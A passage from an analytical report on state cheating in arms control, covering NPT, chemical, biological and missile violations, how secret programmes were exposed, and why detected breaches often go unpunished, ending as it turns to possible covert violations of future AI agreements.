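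*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014), which covers international treaties more generally, finds that personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates a ruling party, sign more agreements than democracies but comply with them less. Other dictatorships differ little from democracies. All types of government are also less likely to comply with agreements they make with personalist regimes, so a country's compliance record may partly reflect whom it makes agreements with.

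Together with Fuhrmann and Berejikian's result, this suggests that limits on a leader's power matter more than elections. Some dictatorships have such limits, and some elected governments lack them for decisions about weapons.

### Whether the NPT restrains its members

If only states with no interest in nuclear weapons had joined the NPT, a good record among its members would be weak evidence that the treaty works. Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from the effect of which states chose to join. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

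Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled that list in 2016, concluded that membership does reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons, even after allowing for which states choose to join. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* credits them with two explanations: the treaty gives states information about one another, so a state has more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics can encourage a government to comply. But statistical models can't fully account for how much a government wanted nuclear weapons before it joined, so some of the apparent effect may still be due to which states chose to join.

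Kaplow's evidence suggests that the restraint depends on how other members behave. Members were about ten percentage points less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons when the number of violators had been falling, but over 25 points more likely when it had been rising. Kaplow infers that governments comply more readily when they trust others to do the same. This gives some support to the idea that believing other states are cheating encourages a state to cheat, which the Soviet biological weapons case left uncertain.

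Governments could not react to programmes they did not know about, so Kaplow repeated his analysis on the assumption that some states learned of a programme only after five years. The relationship remained, but his figures are still based on what researchers know now rather than what governments believed at the time.

### How institutions might prevent cheating

Several institutions could make a government less likely to cheat. A parliament that controls spending can ask what a secret programme is for, and opposition parties gain by exposing one. Way and Weeks cite earlier work suggesting that openness makes it harder for military and scientific officials to run a weapons project that no one else controls. Where the press is free, people who object to a secret can take it to a journalist.

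Courts can protect journalists and their sources, but they can also enforce secrecy, as Germany's supreme court did in 1931. Public opinion does not always favour restraint, because voters who want nuclear weapons may reward a leader for seeking them.

The press and opposition parties discourage cheating largely by making detection more likely. Constraints on a leader could also prevent cheating more directly, because officials or coalition partners can block a violation before it starts. Fuhrmann and Berejikian's finding fits this second explanation but does not rule out the first, since the more people a leader has to consult, the more people might leak.

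How a government is organised may also matter, whether or not it is democratic. *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* (2023) argues that states with many separate agencies comply less than those with a single, streamlined bureaucracy. Officials who favour an agreement may all work in one agency and have little influence over the others. For example, a foreign ministry that negotiated a treaty may know little about what the army is doing.

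A survey experiment could show whether officials in democracies care more about compliance. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes one involving 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, some democratic and some authoritarian. The bureaucrats are shown hypothetical treaties that differ in subject, the values they promote, how they are enforced and how well other democracies and autocracies comply, so the researchers can estimate how much each feature changes an official's support for complying.

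They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller difference for technical agreements and for agreements that most other autocracies respect. They have not yet reported results. Schmid's CV, dated January 2026, lists the study as work in progress with a pre-analysis plan, a document that sets out in advance how researchers will test their predictions (Schmid 2026).

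Even clear results would be only indirect evidence about secret weapons programmes. Leaders and a few advisers usually decide on those, while the survey covers officials from ministries and agencies in ten policy areas. An official may also support a hypothetical treaty but obey an order to break a real one, and officials in a dictatorship may hesitate to tell a researcher that they would break the rules. Stockholm University's page on the wider project, *Research project Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)*, reports that participants in a 2025 workshop thought autocracies cooperate more than earlier theories suggest. That may not mean they comply more, since the personalist regimes in Chyzh's study sign agreements readily but comply poorly.

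### Few violators, hidden cases and biased accusers

Only nine NPT violators are known, so one more case could weaken the evidence that the type of government matters. Suppose a third of the treaty's members were democracies. If the type of government made no difference, the chance that all nine violators would be non-democracies would be (2/3)⁹, or about 3%. If a tenth violator were discovered and it was a democracy, the chance of finding at most one democracy among the ten would be about 10%, which most researchers would not consider strong evidence. South Korea, a democracy, could be the tenth case because of its undeclared enrichment experiments, depending on how one counts work that the government says it did not order.

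The real difference between dictatorships and democracies could be larger than the recorded one if some dictatorships' programmes were never discovered, or smaller if democracies were treated leniently. There is some evidence of leniency in *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation* (Shymanska 2018), which finds that the United States tends to excuse democracies that develop nuclear weapons, especially those aligned with it, and to put pressure on dictatorships. Shymanska considers this a deliberate strategy, and adds that alignment with the United States can also soften the punishment of a dictatorship. Citizens of democracies seem to judge in a similar way. According to *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance*, by Democracy Without Borders, they are more forgiving when an agreement with another democracy runs into trouble than when an autocracy behaves in the same way.

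A government may know what its allies are doing even when it does not punish them, so unequal punishment does not prove that the historical record is biased. The data on nuclear programmes include several democracies, such as India, Israel and Sweden, which suggests that researchers do not simply overlook them. Bias is a greater concern in lists of alleged treaty violations, because a government choosing whom to accuse has to consider how the accusation could hurt its own interests. The United States, for example, would lose more by accusing an ally than by accusing Russia.

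## How secret weapons programmes were found out

Most of the governments that cheated had no free press or inquisitive parliament that could have exposed a secret weapons programme. Outsiders usually learned about their programmes from people who fled or spoke out, or from inspectors, satellites, accidents and intercepted cargo. In Syria, much of the evidence came out only after the government fell.

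The table compares twelve programmes. The exposure date is when strong evidence first reached a foreign government or the public, as far as historians know. Intelligence agencies may have known about some programmes earlier and kept quiet, in which case those programmes were hidden for less time than the table shows. A few of the twelve, including the Soviet nerve agent programme, broke no treaty when they began.

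| Programme | Approximate start | First credible exposure | Route | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981–82 | 1983 | Satellite | 1–2 |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | Inspectors' samples | 3 |
| Germany's military work in the Soviet Union | 1922 | 1926 | Aggrieved business partner, then the press | 4 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | 2011 | American monitoring of missile tests | About 6 |
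| Iran's undeclared nuclear work | By 1995 | 2002 | Exiles | At least 7 |
| Libya's centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | Intercepted shipment | 8 |
| Iraq's biological weapons | 1985 | 1995 | Inspectors, then a defector | 10 |
| Taiwan's nuclear work after a 1976 promise | About 1977 | 1988 | Informant who defected | Up to 11 |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons | 1979 | 1991 | Inspectors, after a war | 12 |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 (doubts), 2026 (weapons) | Inspectors, then the fall of the regime | 1, then about 13 |
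| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | 1979 (disputed), 1989 | Accident, then a defector | 8, then 18 |
| Soviet nerve agents | Early 1970s | 1992 | Dissident | About 20 |

Half of these programmes took ten years or more to expose convincingly. The enormous radar took the least time to expose, and the two Soviet programmes that worked mainly in laboratories took the longest. These times probably understate how long a government can keep a programme secret, because the table cannot include programmes that nobody has found.

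### Insiders who talked

When Taiwan joined the NPT, it was exploring nuclear weapons, partly in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research was officially civilian but had close ties to the military, and it ran a Canadian-supplied reactor well suited to making plutonium. In 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised to give up reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, but secret work continued.

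Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel who had studied in the United States, became the institute's deputy director. The CIA recruited him in the early 1980s, and he informed on the programme for several years. In January 1988 his wife took their children to Japan, apparently on holiday, and he left Taiwan separately with the CIA's help. President Chiang Ching-kuo died a few days later. American officials confronted the new president, Lee Teng-hui, and Taiwan agreed to shut the reactor and end the weapons work. Chang later said he had feared what ambitious politicians and generals might do with a bomb.

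The CIA already knew much of what Chang could tell it. His departure probably mattered because the United States could then use the information without endangering him. The United States also had unusual influence over Taiwan, which relied on it for arms and reactor fuel.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, exposed a Soviet nerve agent programme without leaving the country. He had worked for 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed a new family of these agents, later known as Novichok. Part of his job was to check whether traces of the chemicals were escaping to places where foreign spies might detect them, and he found dangerous amounts outside the institute. He described the programme in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but few people noticed.

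Mirzayanov tried again in September 1992, when he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article in *Moscow News*. They wrote that Russia had kept developing chemical weapons while it negotiated a treaty to ban them. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the next month and accused him of revealing state secrets. The accusation helped to confirm his story, because it implied that the secrets were real. In 1993 Vladimir Uglev, who had helped to create the agents, publicly supported him. Prosecutors tried Mirzayanov behind closed doors in early 1994 and dropped the case that March.

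Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in January 1993. The treaty bans all chemical weapons, but its inspectors work mainly from lists of chemicals, which did not include the new agents. Member states added the agents to the lists in 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's public warning, and only after one of them was used in an attempt to kill a former Russian spy in England.

An insider can expose a programme only if he is free to leave or to speak. He also needs a listener who believes him, which Mirzayanov did not have in 1991. Usually he needs a second source to support his account, as Alibek supported Pasechnik's.

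### Insiders who were wrong or lied

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans passed about 100 reports on his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which knew him by the code name "Curveball". They did not let American intelligence officers question him.

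In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited Curveball, without naming him, as an eyewitness. German officials had already warned the CIA that they could not verify his story. Days after the speech, UN inspectors visited the site where Curveball said the trucks had operated and found a solid wall where he had described an entrance. No mobile weapons laboratories turned up after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

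Powell told the Security Council that other sources supported the story. One was another Iraqi defector, whom American military intelligence had labelled a fabricator in 2002. The warning did not reach the people preparing Powell's speech.

A second source is valuable only if it is independent of the first. Suppose that one defector in five invents his story. If two defectors give their accounts independently, the chance that both invented them is one in 25, but if the second is repeating what he heard from the first, the chance is still one in five. Exiles who want the same government overthrown may not be independent even if they have never met.

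A listener's expectations also affect how testimony is used. American and British leaders made far more use of what Hussein Kamel said about hidden weapons work than of his claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Physical evidence is a better check on a witness than another witness with the same motives. For example, after the NCRI named Natanz as a secret nuclear site, anyone could look for the building in commercial satellite images.

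### A ship on its way to Libya

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but wanted a nuclear weapon. In 1995 it revived its nuclear programme and soon began buying centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, which travelled to Libya through Dubai.

American and British intelligence had informants in the network and learned of a shipment aboard the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter. In October 2003 the ship's owner agreed to divert it to Taranto, in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They reportedly missed another container of parts, which reached Libya the following March.

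On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Observers disagree about how much the seizure contributed to this. Libya had approached Britain about its weapons in March, seven months before the ship reached Taranto, and it wanted relief from sanctions. But it let American and British experts visit its weapons sites only after the seizure had made denial much harder. The seizure probably sped up a decision that Libya was already considering.

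Intercepting a shipment is possible only if the violator needs goods from abroad and somebody knows which cargo to stop. Iraq reduced the risk of interception in the 1980s by avoiding sensitive foreign help. Satellite images can reveal a programme only if it includes something visible from above and an analyst has a reason to look in the right place. Accidents may leave evidence, but outsiders still have to reach it, which took more than a decade at Sverdlovsk.

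### What inspectors found in Syria after Assad

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013. According to AP (2026), it did so to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* puts Syria's declared stock at about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, later confirmed that all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 had been destroyed. It also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

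Inspectors soon suspected that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. They have reported 26 issues with it since 2014, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The Syrian human rights group SNHR reports that Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by October 2024 to admit things it had left out.

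The treaty offered a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which a member can request at short notice and the inspected state cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). But no government requested one in Syria, where inspectors would have had to work in the middle of a war.

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was overthrown in December 2024. Inspectors have visited more than 20 sites since March 2025, many of which they could not reach while he was in power, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). They also took samples and interviewed experts from the old programme. The new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more with over 7,500 pages in March. Samples from a group of buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

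In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reports that the bombs were of the type used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them removed little immediate danger.

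The latest findings date from November 2026. On 24 November, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The day before, a Syrian minister had announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, and the new government benefits from appearing cooperative. But the OPCW's own May report supports the main claim that Syria's old declaration left out weapons.

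Russia told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had dragged out the dispute over Syria's declaration for political reasons, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The weapons found in May make this hard to believe. The inspectors were right to doubt the declaration, but they needed about twelve years and a change of government to find what was missing from it.

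Parts of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never be found. The OPCW has information that over 100 sites may have had some role in it, besides the 26 that Syria declared. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the Syrian authorities reported the location to the OPCW. Israeli air strikes may have destroyed evidence at other sites. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

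When a regime falls, inspectors gain access and former staff have fewer reasons to stay silent. But Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Military Times that former officials could also sell hidden material to armed groups. And other governments cannot count on a regime falling in time to stop a programme.

### The arithmetic of leaks

It may seem that a large secret project is bound to leak. If each member of staff has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people exposes it within *t* years is

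1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If each of a project's 500 staff has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it each year, the chance of exposure is about 39% in one year and 92% over five. The result depends heavily on the 0.1%, which is an invented figure.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests a much lower chance of exposure than the example's 0.1% per person per year. Its civilian branch, Biopreparat, is commonly estimated to have had 30,000 to 40,000 staff. If it had that many throughout the 15 years from its start in 1974 to Pasechnik's defection in 1989, they would have worked 450,000 to 600,000 person-years before one of them exposed it. That implies a chance of about 0.0002% per person per year, roughly 500 times lower than in the example. At 0.1%, a staff of 30,000 would have exposed the programme in less than two weeks, on average.

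The estimate is rough, partly because it rests on a single exposure. Biopreparat also grew over time, so if its average size was half the usual figure, the implied rate would double. But the true rate is unlikely to have been many times higher, because at five times the estimate, the programme would have had less than a 1% chance of staying secret for as long as it did.

Most staff also knew too little to expose much. If only 1,000 of them understood what the programme was for, the implied rate for those people would be about 0.007% a year. That is still 15 times lower than in the example, so the staff's limited knowledge doesn't fully explain the silence.

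Closed borders probably explain much of the rest. Soviet citizens needed permission to go abroad, and people who knew military secrets rarely got it, though Pasechnik did and defected on a trip to France. Those who did travel usually had to leave their families behind, whereas Chang could get his family out of Taiwan by sending them on holiday. A scientist who tried to expose the programme from inside the Soviet Union risked prison, and until the late 1980s he had no free newspaper to approach.

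Travel also lets foreign intelligence agencies meet and recruit people. At the Soviet rate, a project with 500 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of exposure within five years, instead of 92%. The number of people who know a secret is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last unless we also know how easily they can leave or speak.

The formula also wrongly assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. When a government weakens, many may decide to talk at about the same time. Mirzayanov's second article and Alibek's departure for the United States both came in 1992, within a year of the Soviet Union's collapse.

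### The record of the strongest verification systems

The table is a poor guide to how well inspections can work, because several of the programmes faced weak inspections or none. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement. For the NPT, this was IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol. For American-Russian agreements, it was the inspections and satellite monitoring under the INF Treaty and the later treaties on long-range weapons. For bans on nuclear tests, it was a network of about 300 sensor stations that can detect explosions from far away.

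Baker found "zero known major failures" in any of them. At most a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected every known attempt. Older and weaker systems did worse. IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s, although other governments discovered the programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before they produced a weapon.

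This is encouraging, but a violation that nobody discovered would not count as a known failure. There are also very few known attempts. If there were three, a system that catches half of all violators would have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

The record also depends on what counts as detection. The United States detected the 9M729 but took several years to recognise the violation. The detection came from American intelligence, since the INF Treaty's inspections had already ended. Iran is harder to reconcile with Baker's conclusion. While applying the Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal, it kept equipment and material from its old programme at Turquzabad. Inspectors went there only after Israel had publicly identified the site. It is debatable whether this was a major failure, since the site was for storage.

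States also choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol, and those with the most to hide have a strong reason to refuse. The good record may therefore be partly due to which states accepted the strongest inspections. Baker's finding is still evidence for such inspections, because strong monitoring may be one reason so few states are known to have tried to cheat under it.

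## What detection cost the violators, and which conditions recur

Better inspections would probably have exposed some of these programmes sooner, but exposure does a violator little harm unless other governments respond. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961 what happens "after detection". Governments were then discussing a nuclear test ban, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests.

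### Why detection may not deter

Iklé had made this argument a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it expects to gain more than it loses. Iklé considered four consequences it might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further.

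In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) reports that Iklé doubted world opinion, sanctions or restoring the military balance would be enough to deter cheating. The world soon forgets a violation. Economic and political sanctions work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones, and the injured country may drop them to protect policies it values more. Restoring the military balance only cancels the violator's gain. Iklé described the cheater's view of this response as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

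The fourth response, such as an arms build-up that leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated, should deter more. But the injured country has to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race, and the violator has to believe beforehand that it will. A simple formula shows how much this belief matters. Let *q* be the chance of detection and *r* the chance that the other side punishes a breach it has detected. Let G be what the violator gains if it escapes punishment, and P what it loses, compared with complying, if it does not. Cheating is a bad bet if

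qrP > (1 − qr)G.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of detection, *q*, is 0.9 and the chance of a response, *r*, is 0.3. The penalty, P, then has to be more than 2.7 times the gain. Perfect detection lowers this only to about 2.3 times. If detection stays at 0.9 and the chance of a response doubles to 0.6, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain is enough. If the other side will do no more than restore the balance, P is zero and the condition cannot hold. In Coe and Vaynman's model, *r* is in effect 1, because a state always loses its reward for complying when its rival catches it arming.

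Several of the obstacles that Iklé described should matter most in democracies, because a dictator has fewer people to persuade. Voters have to pay for a build-up, and he expected doves to oppose military measures on the grounds that they would increase the risk of nuclear war. He also thought the evidence had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Britain's loss of interest in enforcing Versailles fits this argument, but the American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar does not, since the United States demanded its removal for six years under two presidents.

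### Why known violations go unpunished

The consequences for violators varied widely. Iraq faced 12 years of sanctions and an invasion, while the Soviet Union received private complaints about its biological weapons. Britain responded to years of German naval cheating by agreeing to let Germany have submarines.

The difference is partly due to how much each side cared. Koch and colleagues find that in three of their four cases, including North Korea, the violator generally had much more at stake than the governments trying to enforce the agreement. They think the threat of military action works best on such a violator, but few governments will risk a war over a breach that does not threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. Even American allies doubted that the Krasnoyarsk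 radar was a serious matter. Koch and colleagues very much doubt that these allies would have held out for six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

Governments also disagree about evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "yellow rain" affair. The administration failed to convince many friendly governments, and according to Roberts, they trusted later American accusations less. He adds that some governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. The accuser may be unable to settle the argument without exposing an informant or revealing what its satellites can see.

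No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the CWC, perhaps because making an accusation is risky. A government that demanded one would be publicly accusing another state and might have to reveal how it got its information. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and make the suspect look innocent.

A government that discovers a breach may even help to hide it. It has good reason to speak out if it can make the violator stop. Otherwise it may prefer to keep quiet, because exposing the breach may lead other governments to break the agreement too, either to defend themselves against the violator or because they conclude that fewer states obey the rule than they had thought.

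Political scientists who tested this reasoning on declassified American records found that the United States had concealed what it knew about the nuclear programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons or Soviet nuclear protection. That summer Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret.

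The United States treated South Korea differently in the mid-1970s because it expected pressure to work. South Korea depended on American military protection, trade and loans. Officials leaked news of its programme to the press and threatened to cut military aid, and in December 1976 South Korea suspended the programme. American officials did not expect Brazil to give in, but they saw little risk that its neighbours would follow it, so they did not hide what they knew about its programme.

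These records are good evidence of American motives, but they show less about how governments treat treaty violations. Four of the five states whose programmes the United States concealed were outside the NPT at the time. The fifth, Iraq, was a member, but the United States learned how advanced Iraq's enrichment work was only after the Gulf War, so it cannot have been hiding the full extent of the programme. The practice still matters to a government considering cheating, because it suggests that a state that discovers a programme too advanced to reverse may keep quiet about it. It also makes agreements less reassuring, because members who know that the best-informed state conceals some breaches cannot treat its silence as a sign that others are complying.

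Even when a violation is known, enforcement is selective. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* paired each state that had a nuclear weapons programme or nuclear weapons with every state that might have punished it, for each year from 1957 to 2001. The second state threatened or imposed sanctions on strategic materials in only 0.6% of these cases, and attacked nuclear facilities or considered doing so in 0.1%. Neighbours were more likely to act, and the percentages are low partly because most countries had no quarrel with the state they were paired with.

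Kaplow also found that states belonging to more of the treaties on nuclear security and non-proliferation received milder treatment. He estimated each state's support for non-proliferation from its record on 22 agreements. Among pairs of states with a real risk of confrontation, a state with a high score (one standard deviation above the mean) was about nine percentage points less likely to be sanctioned than a state with a low score (one standard deviation below). The other state was also about ten percentage points less likely to consider attacking it. Kaplow thinks this is because other governments see a state with a good record as less dangerous and easier to win back. Another possible explanation is that such states were on better terms with the governments that might have punished them. He controlled for voting at the UN, but votes are a rough measure of friendship.

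NPT membership itself had the opposite effect. Depending on the model, members' odds of being sanctioned were about four to eight times those of non-members with similar programmes. This suggests that breaking a promise makes punishment more likely, although a broader record of cooperation can reduce that risk. A government that planned to cheat might therefore benefit from joining some minor agreements first.

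A violator can also end up worse off even if nobody decides to punish it. Blandford argues in a law journal that states that broke security commitments have historically faced hostile alliances, more heavily armed rivals and less informal cooperation. The 9M729 is a partial example, since the United States began work on its own ground-launched missile in response. But this harm depends on rivals being willing to arm themselves. Roberts notes that the United States will not answer a Russian breach of the BWC by rebuilding the biological arsenal it gave up in 1969.

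### The cases compared

The table compares seven violations with the naval treaties, which the parties mostly kept. "Strong" means there is good evidence that a condition held when the government was deciding whether to cheat, "mixed" means it held only partly or the evidence is unclear, and "absent" means the evidence points the other way. Iraq has two rows because its circumstances changed so much after the Gulf War.

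| Case | High military value | Civilian cover | Closed political system | Weak detection odds | Low expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany | Mixed: useful mainly for later expansion | Mixed: good for aircraft, poor for tanks | Mixed: free press, secretive army | Mixed: work abroad was hard to see, but the Allies knew of much else | Mixed: threats of occupation faded |
| Soviet biological weapons | Mixed: many officers doubted their use | Strong: vaccine and drug plants | Strong: no independent press or parliament | Strong: no inspections | Strong: Security Council veto |
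| Krasnoyarsk radar | Mixed: useful, but a legal site existed | Absent: claim of space tracking was weak | Strong: Politburo decided in secret | Absent: planners expected discovery | Strong: planners expected a mild response |
| Russia's 9M729 | Mixed: Russia had other ways to strike Europe | Absent: cover came from other missile tests | Strong: increasingly closed under Putin | Mixed: launches visible, breach hard to recognise | Mixed: inferred from Russia's conduct |
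| Iraq before 1991 | Strong: Saddam wanted to end Israel's monopoly | Mixed: research centre helped, undeclared buildings mattered more | Strong: dictatorship | Strong: inspectors saw only declared sites | Absent: Israel had already bombed a reactor |
| Iraq after 1991 | Strong: Saddam thought such weapons had saved him | Mixed: some plants passed as civilian | Strong: dictatorship | Mixed: inspections were far stronger than Saddam first expected | Mixed: sanctions for lying, possible war for keeping weapons |
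| Iran | Strong: a bomb could deter stronger enemies | Mixed: good for enrichment, poor for weapons design | Strong: exiles, not the local press, exposed it | Strong: earlier visits had found nothing | Mixed: little evidence of what leaders expected |
| Naval treaties (mostly kept) | Strong: battleships were highly prized | Absent: a battleship has no civilian twin | Mixed: democracies, fascist Italy and a secretive Japan | Absent: rivals could watch large ships being built | Absent: rivals could build more ships in reply |

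A closed political system is the condition most common to the violations, with Weimar Germany as a partial exception. But Italy and Japan kept to the main naval limits despite their closed governments, and closed government predicts cheating no better here than it did among NPT members.

High military value is no better at separating violators from compliers. It is strong in only three of the seven violations, and it is also strong in the case of compliance.

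Civilian cover was strong in one violation and absent in two. Where it was poor, violators found other cover, such as permitted missile tests or a foreign country that inspectors could not enter. Having some kind of cover may matter more than whether it is civilian.

As the last two columns of the table show, every violation involved weak detection, low penalties, or both. Krasnoyarsk shows that a government may cheat even when it expects discovery, and Iraq before 1991 shows that it may cheat even when it has reason to fear a severe penalty. Neither weak detection nor low penalties applied to battleships under the naval treaties, and the parties kept those limits. Some of the same navies built overweight cruisers, a breach that rivals were less likely to notice or to care about. The formula implies this pattern, because a low chance of detection or a low chance of punishment can be enough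 to make cheating worthwhile.

After 1987 the Soviet Union destroyed its INF missiles while, under the same leadership, Biopreparat kept working on biological weapons in violation of the BWC. It gave up the missiles even though they had clearer military value. Only the INF Treaty had inspectors, but inspections may not explain the whole difference, because Gorbachev also wanted that treaty for political reasons and had inherited the biological programme.

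### Suspicion and resentment

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the only case in which people on the violating side clearly believed a rival was cheating, and even there it is uncertain whether the top leadership shared that belief. Russia accused the United States of breaking the INF Treaty, but the accusations would have been useful to Russia whether or not it believed them. Saddam resented Israel's nuclear weapons, but Israel had never joined the NPT and so was not cheating on it. Belief that others are cheating may still lead more states to violate an agreement after the first violation. American officials worried enough about this to conceal other states' nuclear programmes. Kaplow separately found that NPT members were more likely to seek nuclear weapons when violations were increasing, which is consistent with that worry.

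Resentment of an imposed treaty helps explain why Weimar Germany and post-1991 Iraq cheated, but not why the Soviet Union did or why Iraq had earlier breached the NPT. Iran and Russia are in between, because in each case an earlier government had accepted the treaty. Japan resented the naval ratio but largely respected it until it could legally withdraw, which suggests that a right to withdraw may give a resentful government an alternative to cheating, although Russia cheated despite having that right.

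Imposing a treaty by force does not by itself make it fail, either. Koch and colleagues point out that West Germany readily accepted disarmament after 1945, when the country had been invaded and its old leadership was gone. After 1918, much of Germany's military leadership had remained in place, and many Germans refused to admit defeat. Iraq in 1991 was more like Germany in 1918, because Saddam was still in power. Whether leaders who want to reverse a defeat remain in place may therefore matter more than whether the treaty was imposed by force.

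### What so few cases can support

The counterexamples in the table show that states can cheat without civilian cover. They also show that neither weak detection nor low expected penalties is individually necessary for cheating, if the Soviet participants described their expectations honestly and Saddam took Israel's threat seriously.

We cannot tell from these cases how common a condition is among violators generally. If a third of all violations lacked some condition, there would still be about a 6% chance that all seven cases had it. That assumes the cases are independent, but they involve only four countries. If half of all violating governments lacked the condition, the chance that all four had it would be about the same. The table also has only one row for compliance, and the naval treaties differed from the others in ways it doesn't record, including how easily a party could leave.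 Several marks are debatable, especially because anyone filling in the table already knows which governments cheated.

The column for expected penalties is the hardest to fill in, because historians usually know much more about what happened after a violation than about what leaders expected when they decided to cheat. A light punishment doesn't show that the government had expected one. Krasnoyarsk is unusual because participants described their expectations, though only years later.

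The penalty can also differ greatly from what a reasonable leader would have predicted. Iran's leaders in the 1990s could hardly have foreseen the attacks of 2025. Iraq's bomb programme ended in a war that Iraq started by invading Kuwait, so the destruction of its nuclear plants was only partly a penalty for cheating.

The most effective threats leave the least evidence, because a government that decides not to cheat for fear of the response is never penalized. The penalties on record fell on governments that cheated anyway, perhaps because they expected to escape punishment or thought they could withstand it. A history of mild punishments may therefore show that enforcement is weak, or that stronger threats had already deterred the violations that would have provoked a harsher response.

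## Why a state might cheat on an AI agreement, and where the comparison with weapons fails

AI agreements could vary widely in what they forbid. Daley (2026) considers a modest one in *Proving the Negative*, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Stricter proposals would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. A government could break either kind of agreement with a covert AI project, which is forbidden AI development that its sponsor hides.

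Weak detection and low penalties fit the historical violations best, but how much risk a government accepts depends on what it hopes to gain.

### The expected value of a lead

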